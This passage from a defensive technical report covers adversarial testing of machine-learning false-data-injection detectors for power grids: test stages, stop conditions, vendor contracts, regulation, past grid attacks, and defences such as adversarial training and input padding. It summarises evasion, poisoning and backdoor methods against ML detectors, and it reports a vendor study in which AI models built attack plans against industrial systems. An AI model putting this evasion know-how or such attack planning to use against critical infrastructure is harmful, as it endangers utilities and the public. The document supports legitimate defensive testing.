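| Recorded data | Archived readings and traffic | Copies of the records | The detector misses too many ordinary attacks at the false-alarm rate the control room can handle |
| Digital twin | Grid model and control-centre software | Simulated readings | The twin does not reproduce normal operation, or an undetected attack exceeds the utility's harm limit |
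| Hardware testbed | Devices, messages and operators | Anything inside the isolated testbed | Traffic leaves the testbed, or a device behaves in a way the plan did not foresee |
| Passive trial | Live data, copied one way | A second copy of the live data | The trial affects a live system, the grid enters an emergency, or a real intrusion seems possible |

Testers working with recorded data first set the alarm threshold. If the control room can investigate two false alarms a day and the detector makes 1,440 decisions a day, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.14%. A detection rate the vendor measured at a 1% false-alarm rate is therefore little help. Testers measure how many ordinary attacks the detector catches at the lower rate, with the data in time order. If the detector fails this test, the utility can send it back without paying for an attack team.

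A digital twin is a simulation that engineers keep matched to one grid's current topology and software. The attack team can run its adaptive searches on the twin thousands of times, and the simulated dispatch program shows how much harm each undetected attack would do. Before the searches begin, engineers have to test the twin itself. If the detector raises two false alarms a day on recorded data and twenty on the twin's normal data, it is reacting to differences between the twin and the grid. It might detect simulated attacks for the same reason, which would make the measured detection rate too high. If an attack exceeds the harm limit, this step ends, and the utility can either return the detector to the vendor or check the attack on hardware.

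In a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, real meters, gateways and relays connect to a computer that simulates the rest of the grid in real time. If each episode takes 30 minutes and restoring every device to a known state takes another 30, a team can run about eight episodes in a working day, or 160 in four weeks. Even if the detector caught the same attack in all 160 episodes, its true miss rate for that attack could still be nearly 2%.

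Suppose the search on the twin found 40 attack episodes that the detector missed, and 31 of them also succeed on the testbed. Those 31 are stronger evidence than the other nine that the detector can be evaded, because they worked despite real delays and rounding. If the nine failed because messages arrived at the wrong time, an attacker who had studied the delays might correct the timing, so the team should get a second attempt at them. The team should also replay some attacks that failed on the twin, since real delays may make them succeed.

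One person outside the attack team should have the authority to halt a hardware test at any moment and know how to disconnect the equipment.

In the passive trial, the detector receives live data but has no influence on the grid. The utility sends the data out through a one-way link, in line with advice from CISA and its partners to push data out of operational networks without giving AI systems a lasting connection into them. The trial measures false alarms on an unaltered copy of the data and detection on a second copy that the attack team has altered. No one puts false data into the live system.

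The trial has to last long enough to include maintenance outages and changes of season. A trial that produces 180 false alarms in 90 days averages two a day, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 2.3 if the alarms are independent. False alarms tend to come in clusters, so the uncertainty is larger. A passive trial also cannot measure harm, because the real dispatch program never acts on the altered copy of the data. After the first dispatch interval, the copy no longer matches what the grid would have done under attack, so the consequences can only be measured on the digital twin.

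The stop conditions for a passive trial should also include numerical limits. In a fictional generator-maintenance example from CISA and its partners, data collection may use no more than 80% of network bandwidth. A utility could similarly limit the delay that copying adds to its live readings. If the detector flags something that might be a real intrusion, the trial stops and the utility's incident responders take over.

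### Who does what

The vendor gives the attack team the detector's parameters, threshold and input processing. It also supplies a history of the training data that shows where each batch came from, who labelled it and who could have altered it. This history is needed to judge how exposed the detector is to poisoning. Each version needs an identifier, such as a cryptographic hash of the model file, to confirm that the detector in the test report is the one in service.

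CISA and its partners advise utilities to require certain things in vendor contracts, such as explicit details of AI features, a list of software components, the location of hosted models, and notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. Operators should also be able to switch AI features off under agreed conditions. The list does not include the model's parameters or help with adversarial tests, so a utility that wants them has to add them before it signs.

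Some vendors will refuse to share their parameters. As a compromise, the vendor can give the team a sealed machine that answers unlimited queries. The team can then run strong searches, but nobody outside the vendor can produce a proof, and the report must describe the test as a partial-knowledge test.

The utility supplies the grid's topology, including planned outages, and a map of which readings pass through which gateway. It also decides how much harm it can accept and how many alarms its operators can investigate. For example, it might require that no undetected attack hide more than 10 MW on a chosen line. The utility should set this limit before the test, because afterwards it will be tempting to choose one that the detector meets.

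The attack team should be independent of both the vendor and the utility staff who chose the detector, and its pay should not depend on the result. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed that inventors who attack their own defences can miss weaknesses that outsiders then find. The team needs power engineers as well as machine-learning specialists, since the utility may learn nothing from an attack that ignores the residual test.

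Few small utilities can pay for all this. According to NERC, small utilities outnumber large ones by more than ten to one and struggle to attract people who know both security and engineering. Several customers of one vendor could share the cost of studying its detector. Each utility would still need its own search for harmful attacks, because which attacks are feasible depends on the local network and meters.

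### Confidentiality, disclosure and retesting

A test puts the network model, the detector's parameters and a collection of false readings that work in one place, and these are the things an attacker would most like to have. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams and similar engineering data stay valuable to attackers for a long time, and that a model trained on process measurements may retain some of that information. The parties should agree in advance on who will hold the material, on which machines, and when they will delete it.

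The same agencies advise against exposing production data in test environments, which is a problem for a test that begins with recorded measurements. Replacing substation names helps, but scrambling the values would destroy the physical relations that the test depends on. A sensible solution is to give the test environment the same protection as the control centre's archive.

When the team finds a serious weakness, it should tell the vendor first and set a fixed period for the repair. Other utilities may run the same model, so the vendor also has to warn them, and the contract should forbid the vendor from suppressing the finding. Outsiders need only a summary with the threat model, the rates and the version tested. Only the utility and the people repairing the detector should have the false readings.

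A test result applies to one version of the detector on one configuration of the grid. If only the threshold changes, testers can recalculate error rates from saved scores, but they need to repeat the search for attacks because an attacker would now aim at a different decision boundary. After retraining, they should replay the old attacks, run a new adaptive search and renew any proofs. Replaying old attacks is quick but provides only weak evidence, because retraining can fix known weaknesses while introducing new ones. If the detector gets a new type of input or a new network design, testers should repeat the full sequence of tests.

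This makes frequent updates burdensome. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep refining their models with new operational data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. A detector that updates itself every night cannot go through a serious attack test each time, and it gives an attacker a new chance every day to poison its training data. Scheduled updates, perhaps once a quarter, would let operators follow both pieces of advice with a manageable amount of testing.

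### What a usable test report contains

A vendor's claim that its detector "withstood adversarial testing" is almost useless without details. The test report should include enough detail for another team to repeat the test and for the utility to see which attackers the test covers. The example below is hypothetical.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version fingerprint, threshold, input processing, last training date |
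| Grid | Topology and outages during the test, grid model, residual threshold |
| Threat model | Intruder's reach (60 readings), insider's knowledge, with all eight fields filled in |
| Data | 1,000 attacked snapshots from 120 separate days, tested in time order |
| Attacks tried | Every method, including failures, with its search time and number of queries |
| False alarms | 0.14% of decisions, or two a day, from the passive trial |
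| Detection | 94% of ordinary attacks, 52% under the best feasible attack found |
| Proof | 38% of snapshots proved safe over the relaxed set |
| Harm | An undetected attack hid 14 MW on the chosen line; the limit was 10 MW |
| Physical confirmation | 31 of 40 simulated attack episodes succeeded on the testbed |
| Response | Operators acted within 30 minutes in 40 of 100 episodes |
| Validity | Ends with the next retraining or change of meters |

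This detector's worst degradation on the test snapshots is between 42 and 56 percentage points. Whatever the exact figure, the detector fails the utility's requirement because one feasible attack exceeded the harm limit. If the worst attack found had hidden only 8 MW, testers would still need an upper bound on hidden megawatts to conclude that the detector passes.

The report should include failed attacks, which are easy to leave out. Readers will have less confidence in the 52% figure if they know the team spent two days and used one search method than if it had spent two months and used six. The report should also identify which step produced each number and list any test that was stopped early. CISA and its partners recommend keeping timestamped logs of an AI system's inputs and outputs, which would allow another team to recheck the results.

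### Test programmes and their published results

The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory runs a programme called Testing for AI Grid Resilience that could eventually carry out tests of this kind. The programme, described in the laboratory's August 2025 article *TAIGR*, began with a two-day workshop where many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI tools. Participation is voluntary, and experts from utilities, national laboratories and government are to vet the methods. The laboratory can also use its own full-scale test grid, which operates at up to 138 kilovolts.

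The workshop led to AMARANTH, an Idaho National Laboratory project on the safety and resilience of AI in the grid, funded by the department's Grid Deployment Office. Both efforts cover much more than attack detectors, including software that recommends actions to operators. The laboratory's working groups had not yet developed the test procedures, and its account of the two efforts contains no detection rates for learned detectors or any other test results.

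Idaho National Laboratory also offers grid operators a self-assessment, *COGNITO*. It scores the risk of a proposed use of AI from 1 to 45, based on nine categories of consequence such as safety and continuity of service. The utility then defines criteria for moving from a pilot to production, which could help it write its stop conditions. Because the utility supplies the answers itself, a good score is not evidence that a detector works.

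Earlier work at the laboratory did include attacks. Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, studied machine learning for advanced and small modular nuclear reactors, which may have to run remotely or autonomously. They gave research teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University six scenarios: poisoned training data, hidden behaviour planted in a classifier, a back door in the training environment, evasion of an access-control system, an insider extracting information about a model, and misuse of a surveillance system's model.

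Each team subverted a machine-learning system, and the results included misclassified transients, which are sudden changes in a reactor's operation. The project used digital twins of nuclear plants and a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, much like the middle steps of the sequence above. Spirito and colleagues recommend that reactor designers protect their data and models and maintain their own attack team, and that regulators oversee how operators design, validate and introduce models. The attacks show that such models can fail, but they do not measure how much performance degrades, and nuclear plant models are a poor guide to how often a grid detector would miss false data.

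The US defence research agency DARPA tested people and equipment together in its Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS) programme. In exercises on Plum Island, off Long Island, utility engineers and researchers tried to restart a blacked-out grid while a red team kept attacking it. Few other tests have put operators under such realistic pressure. But the exercises focused on restoring power, which good engineers can do even with a mediocre detector, so a successful restart does not measure how often the detector misses evasive attacks.

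MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, published an evaluation of industrial detection products in 2021. Products from five vendors monitored a testbed while evaluators re-enacted an intrusion modelled on Triton, malware that attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in 2017. MITRE reported which steps each product detected and did not rank the vendors. The evaluators followed the same prepared plan for every product, so the results cover a known attack, not one adapted to each detector. The results also omit false-alarm rates and do not separate detections by learned models from those by the products' other methods. A utility can use the results to see which steps of an intrusion a product could observe, but not to estimate how much its detection would degrade under an adapted attack.

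### Advice and binding rules

Most official documents on testing AI in the grid are advice. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Document | Status | Relevance to a detector test |
|---|---|---|
| Joint principles on AI in operational technology | Voluntary | Order of testing, red teaming, logs, fallback |
| NERC white paper on field testing | Proposal | Limited production trials with possible waivers |
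| NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection standards | Binding on the utilities they cover | Security of the systems that a test may touch |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from 2 December 2027 on high-risk systems in critical infrastructure | Resilience to poisoning and evasion |
| European Commission's draft classification guidelines | Not binding | Which detectors count as high-risk |

Besides a sequence of tests, CISA and its partners recommend in their joint principles that operators regularly assess AI systems with red teams and compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events. They also advise setting performance thresholds below which the system reverts to non-AI methods. All of this is voluntary, and they note that current international standards for AI mostly suit office IT, not industrial equipment.

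Utilities must follow NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards on the parts of the North American grid that the standards cover, even during a penetration test. NERC can waive requirements for a field test, but only as part of a project to write or revise a standard. Such a project starts with a formal request that identifies a gap in the standards, and it can take years. Compliance auditors also generally do not accept third-party validation, so a report from an independent attack team would not replace the utility's own evidence.

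The white paper proposes a programme called RETINA, in which NERC's regional bodies would coordinate voluntary trials without waiting for a standards project. The organisers would set the goals, duration, number of volunteers and any waivers in advance, and keep each utility's data confidential. The paper suggests AI as one of the technologies to trial. RETINA was only a concept in the 2024 paper, so it does not give any utility permission to run tests.

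The European Union will legally require some AI systems to be robust against attack. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", to perform consistently throughout their lives, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must have measures against data poisoning and inputs that cause the model to make a mistake, which covers evasion. The article does not specify a test method, budget or acceptable miss rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

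The duty does not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes an amending law that appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that meets the official standards is presumed to comply, but only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

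Whether a grid detector counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on whether it is a safety component. Under Recital 55 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page accordingly treats software that monitors a grid's communication network for intrusions as out of scope. A detector that reads only message traffic would therefore probably not be subject to Article 15.

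Detectors that read grid measurements are harder to classify. The page's high-risk examples include a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown. Its examples outside that category include a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. A detector of false data injection could fit either description. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists six safety functions from the draft guidelines, including detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm. A detector that automatically blocks a dangerous dispatch seems more likely to qualify than one that only informs an operator, but the vendor's stated purpose will also matter.

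The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) would not settle the matter even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A European utility buying a measurement detector now for use beyond 2027 would be prudent to ask which classification the vendor intends to claim and to have the contract include a right to test the detector.

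## Evidence from incidents and from utilities' own practice

The attackers in these tests have months to prepare, control dozens of readings and sometimes have a copy of the detector. Investigations of real intrusions support the first two assumptions but not the third. None of the best-documented attacks on power grids appears to have involved a stealthy injection of false data or a deliberate attempt to evade a learned detector, although a successful attack of either kind might never be documented.

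### The Ukrainian attacks of 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders used the control software of three Ukrainian distribution companies to open breakers at about 30 substations. Some 225,000 customers lost power for up to several hours. A US government team interviewed the companies' staff but did not examine the technical evidence. It concluded that the intruders had operated the breakers remotely. The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for months. They also disabled computers and communication equipment, so crews had to operate breakers by hand to restore power.

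On 17 December 2016, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off power to part of the city for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers also meant to blind the operators and disable protective relays, so that restoring power would damage equipment. That part of the plan failed. Slowik inferred the plan largely from the malware, so it is less certain than the outage.

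Neither attack required false measurements. Once the breakers opened, the meters correctly showed that the lines were dead, so a detector of false data injection would have had nothing to detect. A detector reading network traffic might have flagged the remote sessions or the burst of commands. But the public accounts do not mention a learned detector at any of these companies, so the attacks provide no evidence of how intruders behave when facing one.

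The Ukrainian investigations do provide evidence about how many readings an attacker could alter. Someone who controls a company's SCADA software could tamper with readings from many substations at once, so a threat model with 60 readings behind one data concentrator is reasonable. Chu and colleagues simulated an attacker on the Texas model who controls the meters at more than 800 buses, which goes far beyond anything in the Ukrainian investigations.

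The closest known precedent for hiding physical harm behind false readings is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that attacked an Iranian uranium enrichment plant rather than a power grid. It damaged centrifuges while replaying earlier, normal sensor values to the monitoring systems.

### Recent attacks on energy systems

In late December 2025, attackers hit wind farms, solar farms and a combined heat and power plant in Poland. Dragos attributes the attack to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which it also blames for the 2016 Kyiv outage. ProcessOnline's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026), an account of Dragos's annual report, describes deliberate attempts to affect operations. According to CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, the wind and solar farms lost communication with the grid operator but kept generating electricity.

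In August 2026, *The Telegraph* reported that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown of a British power plant. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) notes that key details remain unknown, including the type of plant and the devices involved, so this case is weaker evidence than the others. In the United States, a group that federal agencies believe is linked to Iran has been attacking industrial controllers since at least March 2026. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists government facilities, water systems and energy among the targets, and says the intruders did not need to exploit a software flaw.

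| Incident | Access gained | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Control software of three distribution companies | About 225,000 customers without power for up to several hours |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Breaker controls at one transmission substation | Part of the city without power for about an hour |
| Poland, 2025 | Systems at wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant | Lost communication, no loss of generation |
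| Britain, 2026 (press report) | Unknown devices at one power plant | Four-day shutdown, no effect on the wider supply |
| United States, 2026 | Controllers at government, water and energy sites | Limited disruption by August, including altered water pressure in some towns |

The attackers in these accounts sent commands, disabled equipment or cut communication. The effects of such actions are usually visible within minutes, which is one reason we know about these attacks. None of the accounts describes attackers altering measurements to agree with one another or making changes designed to fool a model.

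### The objection that real attackers take simpler routes

Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and industry, put this objection in the title of a position paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They argue from case studies that real attackers subvert learned systems with simple tactics, and they could not identify one who had used gradients. Most of their evidence comes from areas such as phishing and malware, but other researchers have applied the argument to intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders rarely have a deployed model's parameters or a way to query it, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. It concludes that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based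 Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is even harder when the detector keeps changing.

The objection is, if anything, more persuasive for power grids, because an intruder who can open breakers does not need to calculate a false state, hide it from two tests and then wait for the dispatch program to overload a line by 10%. Chu and colleagues made much the same point about anyone who can trip lines.

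However, an attacker can search for weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, rather than calculating which change would help most. Hoque and colleagues' evolutionary search against their forest worked similarly, though it needed more queries than an outsider could realistically make.

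Some simple attacks require no search. If an intruder replays a complete set of old readings, as Stuxnet did at the enrichment plant, the readings agree with one another because they once described the real grid. As long as the topology has not changed, the result is a stealthy injection, and the intruder needs neither a network model nor a copy of the detector. A detector that checks each snapshot separately would probably miss it, but one that compares the readings with the time of day or the previous minute might catch it. Testers should therefore include simple, blind attacks as well as optimised ones, because if a detector fails against the simple ones, it hardly matters whether an intruder could obtain its gradients.

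Another reply is that a worst-case test measures what an attacker could do, not how often anyone will try. Suppose a utility expects an intruder to gain control of 60 readings once in 20 years, and its test shows that such an intruder could hide 14 MW on a critical line. Incident records showing that intruders prefer simpler routes might lead the utility to change its estimate to once in 100 years, but an intruder who did control those readings could still hide 14 MW.

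That reply supports the test result, but it doesn't justify spending money on it. If the same intruder could black out a town by opening breakers, the utility should probably deal with that first. Past attacks are also an uncertain guide to future ones, because attackers chose simple routes when those routes were open. They may turn to harder routes as utilities close the simple ones, especially if the harder routes come to require fewer resources.

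### What AI assistance has changed

There is now some evidence that AI is making parts of an attack easier. In August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in the advisory *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to gain access to programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other equipment, and to read and write their data. Energy was among the most targeted sectors. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably gathering information and preparing for later disruption, and that AI had sharply reduced the expertise and time they needed.

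The scripts imitated legitimate monitoring tools so that security teams would overlook them. The agencies do not describe anyone optimising this evasion against a learned detector. They advise owners to establish a baseline of normal behaviour and raise alerts on deviations from it, and vendors often use learned models for this. A script that behaves like a monitoring tool might fall within that baseline even if its user knows nothing about the model.

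The agencies' warning was urgent, but Siemens, the manufacturer, told Starks (2026), in *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*, that it had seen neither an increase in attacks nor unknown vulnerabilities in its industrial products. Both can be true, because reconnaissance may continue for a long time without a visible rise in attacks. Starks also quotes Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, who had not seen an earlier CISA advisory about malicious use of AI scripts against operational technology but noted that the recommended defences were the traditional ones.

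For false-data detectors, the attackers' ability to read data may matter more than the scripts. Brian Proctor, chief executive of the security company Frenos, told Starks that an adversary who has mapped a controller's data knows what normal looks like, and therefore what an operator would miss. Xiao and Weng's simulated attacks based on past measurements support part of this claim. But such attacks would require records from a whole area of the grid, and one controller provides data on only one site.

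In October 2026, Frenos published results from its tests of ten AI models. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three of them constructed attack plans against industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Among models with downloadable weights, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models.

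The study included 2,520 attempts at complete plans. If these were divided equally, each model made 252, and the sampling error on a 90% success rate is about 4 percentage points. Other uncertainties are larger. Frenos sells security products and penetration testing, so it benefits from alarm about attacks. The researchers gave the models information about the targets that a real attacker would first have to collect. They tested planning, and a plan that looks complete may fail on real equipment. However, Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a more capable one could have improved the results.

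None of the tests involved evading a detector. In the threat model, AI assistance mainly affects the attacker's knowledge and the time an attack takes. It does not by itself give an attacker control of more meters, though it may help an intruder who is already inside to reach more of them. The experts Sabin interviewed in August similarly said that AI lets attackers exploit existing weaknesses faster and with less expertise, but does not fundamentally change how they break in. A utility should therefore be slower to assume that an intruder with wide access lacks the skill to design a stealthy injection.

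### What incident records cannot show

An attack enters the incident record only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and reports it, and a stealthy injection is designed to go unnoticed.

Suppose that utilities would notice and report 5% of stealthy injections. By the rule of three used earlier for test results, a record with no such attacks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected total of up to 60 attacks. If utilities would notice and report 90%, the limit is just over three. An empty record is therefore hard to interpret without the detection rate, which nobody knows and which adversarial tests are meant to estimate.

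The record is more informative about large consequences. After a major blackout, engineers investigate by comparing the control centre's data with relay logs, neighbouring utilities' meters and the condition of the equipment. Those sources would probably expose a false picture of the grid, so stealthy injections are unlikely to have caused many large blackouts unnoticed. Smaller effects are easier to miss. If a line runs 8% above its rating for half an hour and nothing trips, engineers may not investigate. An engineer who does might blame an outdated network model, like the one that caused errors in the regional coordinator's estimator in 2003.

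The utility's archive is of limited help because it contains the false readings. Rerunning the residual test on them would give the same reassuring result. An investigator needs measurements that took a different route, such as records stored inside a relay.

SANS, a security training organisation, reports that in many recent industrial incidents defenders concentrated on the integrity of controllers and overlooked the systems that operators use to see and manage the process. A false data injection would corrupt those systems.

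### How utilities use and record AI

To establish that a learned detector missed an attack, an investigator has to know that the detector was running, which version it was and what inputs it received. Regulators are only beginning to ask whether a detector was running.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission began an audit of AI at the state's gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, Utility Dive). Walton reports that the order requires "a complete inventory" of AI uses in the utilities' operations, and that regulators cite risks including cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The utilities must report twice a year and state whether each model is generative or uses classical machine learning, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026).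 The first filings were due within 60 days, by mid-November.

The inventories could show how many New York utilities use learned detectors, a basic figure that is hard to find anywhere. They will provide less information about robustness unless the commission also asks for test results, because a neural network that has withstood months of attack could be listed under the same heading as one that nobody has tested.

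The Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, opened an inquiry into AI in March 2026. *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) presents it as a way to explore how AI could make energy and water delivery more efficient and reliable.

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory review by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, describes utilities that build their own models, buy products that already contain them, or install devices with AI inside, such as smart meters. A utility knows about a detector it trained itself, but it may have to ask the vendor whether a monitoring product it bought contains one, which may make an inventory difficult to compile.

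According to the review, large utilities can try out several tools on their own testbeds and manage risk in more structured ways. Smaller ones often buy products and third-party services and lack the bargaining power to have them changed, so they are the least able to demand the access that a serious adversarial test requires. If many of them buy the same detector, one stolen copy could help an attacker target all of them. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and expect standards to lag behind adoption.

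In a survey by National Grid Partners, the investment arm of the utility National Grid, 42% of utilities planned targeted AI deployments within two years, according to Utility Dive's *Utilities see AI as tool for grid modernization but lack expertise*. Respondents saw promise in uses including regulatory reporting, worker training and remote monitoring of equipment. The 42% counts plans for AI of any kind, so it doesn't measure how many utilities rely on a learned detector or have ever let someone try to evade one.

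## Choosing countermeasures from the test results

The detector in the sample test report failed because an undetected attack hid 14 MW on a line where the utility would accept only 10 MW. Retraining the detector on that attack works if the detector receives enough information to recognise the attack but has not learned to use it. If the information never reaches the detector, the utility will pay for retraining that cannot expose the hidden 14 MW.

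### Diagnosing the failure

A missed attack can have several causes at once, and each has its own sign.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Several different models, retrained on the missed attacks, still miss new examples of them | Another source of data |
| Weak training | A retrained model catches new examples | More varied and harder training attacks |
| Bad threshold | Attacks score differently from normal data, but the alarm rule ignores the difference | A different threshold or rule |
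| Drift | The detector does worse on recent data than on older data | New training data and thresholds |
| Excessive access | The harm falls below the limit if the attacker loses some readings | Protected meters, separate gateways |

If an attacked snapshot and a normal one give a detector identical inputs, it assigns them the same score, and retraining cannot separate them. The header-only detector of Hoque and colleagues would therefore need the reported values as inputs to recognise a false value inside a message.

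It is harder to tell missing information from a poor choice of model. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures*, boosted decision trees trained on 200 labelled snapshots of raw meter readings reached an F1 of at least 0.96 on four of six sets of generated attacks. A support vector machine trained on the same data scored between 0.51 and 0.80 on all six. An engineer who tried only the support vector machine might have concluded that the readings contained too little information.

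In the same study, the alarm rule was clearly at fault. The usual residual test, which has only an upper limit, missed nearly all the generated attacks. Adding a lower limit on the same test statistic caught most of them. Three standard outlier detectors, given every meter's residual, caught at most about 6%, because they look for points far from the normal data and these attacks lie too close to its centre.

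Thresholds derived from theory can also produce too many false alarms. When meter errors were correlated, the conventional threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate gave a rate of 22%. Setting thresholds from recorded normal data kept the rate between about 4% and 6%.

A detector's false-alarm rate can drift within days. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate on the earlier part of a five-day recording of ordinary network traffic produced a rate of 1.4% to 1.6% on the later part. At one decision a minute, that would mean 20 to 23 false alarms a day instead of 14.

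To check whether an intruder would have access to too many readings, the attack team can repeat its search with fewer. If an intruder with 60 readings can hide 14 MW but one with 40 can hide only 6 MW, moving the other 20 to a separate gateway may solve the problem without changing the detector.

### Adversarial training and input padding

Published results for defences are hard to compare because the simulated attackers knew different things.

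| Defence | What the attacker knew about it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The retrained detector, in the strongest test | Training time, sometimes accuracy on ordinary data |
| Input padding | Nothing | Training time |
| Low-noise check | Nothing | Extra false alarms |
| Null-space alignment | Nothing specific to the check | Relearning when the grid changes |
| Voting networks and changing lines | Only the network and line settings they replaced | Computing time, dearer generation |
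| Shuffled meter labels | How many labels, but not which | Key management, errors in the estimate |

Protected meters and query limits are missing from the table because none of these studies measured their effect on evasion.

Adversarial training raised the detection rate of Hoque and colleagues' forest from 26% to 53%. In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain for neural networks on grids of 14 to 300 buses, from 30–40% to 59–64%. But in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, adversarially trained networks detected none of the attacks by an attacker who kept probing the current version.

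The detector's score of zero is less serious than it looks, because the attacker could alter the injection without limit, and almost any fixed detector would score close to zero under that condition. The test shows that an attacker can evade the detector, but it does not measure how much harm the altered injection can still do. Attackers who started with larger injections had to give up more of the injection to evade detection, and a utility would want to know that reduction in megawatts.

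The same networks correctly labelled 90% to 99% of normal readings and ordinary injections, depending on the grid and the attacks used in training. Near 90%, the errors could include far more false alarms than a control room can handle.

Input padding adds extra values to the meter readings before they enter the detector. Riya and colleagues choose readings that have little effect on the decision and pad the input with random values from those readings' usual distributions, drawn afresh for every decision. An attack designed for the unpadded network is then run against a network with different inputs and weights. The padded detectors caught 92% to 96% of evasive attacks. Padding increased training time from 10 to 35 seconds and the time per decision from 0.8 to 0.9 milliseconds.

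The attacker in this test knew the model and its training data but didn't know about the padding, which may explain most of the gain. Padding with zeros, which are perfectly predictable, still caught 93% to 95% of attacks, which suggests that randomness wasn't what stopped the attacker.

The paper also gives an invalid mathematical argument that padding exposes stealthy injections. It treats the padding as extra columns of H, which can only enlarge the set of stealthy injections, because any attack Hc is still available with a coefficient of zero for each new column. An attacker who knew about the padding could also average over many random versions of it, as Athalye and colleagues did to defeat a similar defence for images. Riya and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

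### Checks for low noise and broken physical relations

A neural network trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of all the readings that fit its input. Random meter errors largely cancel out in an average, so the readings it generates contain too little noise. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures* detects such readings with the lower limit on the residual described above. The check needs no examples of attacks and takes less than a microsecond, compared with 45.5 milliseconds for state estimation on the 118-bus grid.

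The check does not help against an attacker who alters genuine readings instead of replacing them, because altered readings keep their original noise. Correlated meter errors also weaken it. A classifier trained on 200 labelled residuals did better, catching at least 98.8% under every type of noise tested, but its false-alarm rate was 6% to 10%.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, look for combinations of readings that the physics rules out. If three identical lines join three buses in a triangle, for example, the flows in the DC model must satisfy

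P₁₂ − P₁₃ + P₂₃ = 0

The method learns such relations from past readings, without a grid model, and raises an alarm when new readings violate them by more than noise would. To preserve the relations, it divides each whole snapshot by a single number and subtracts the average snapshot. Scaling each meter's readings by that meter's own variability, as engineers often do before training a model, would distort them.

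In simulations on grids of 14 to 118 buses, attack periods stood out clearly as long as meter noise stayed below about 0.01 per unit. On the 118-bus grid, F1 fell by less than 0.2 until about 135 meters were missing. When a line opens or its reactance changes, the relations change and the method has to relearn them.

Like the residual test, a perfect version of this check would never detect an injection of the exact form Hc, because such an injection satisfies every linear relation between readings. The paper defines its test attack in this form, so the alarms presumably came from imperfectly learned relations. An attacker who designs an injection against the check might avoid raising alarms.

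These attacks are also designed to change the readings very little. They can shift the estimated state by 5%, but because the flow readings barely change, the estimated flows on metered lines barely change either. A utility worried about hidden overloads may therefore gain less from this check than it would expect from the 5% figure.

### Moving-target defence

A moving-target defence keeps changing the system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. In *Moving Target Defense*, the utility replaces its single neural network with ten that vote, each trained differently, and renews them regularly. It also uses devices to change the reactance of some lines, so that an injection calculated from the old matrix H no longer fits the grid.

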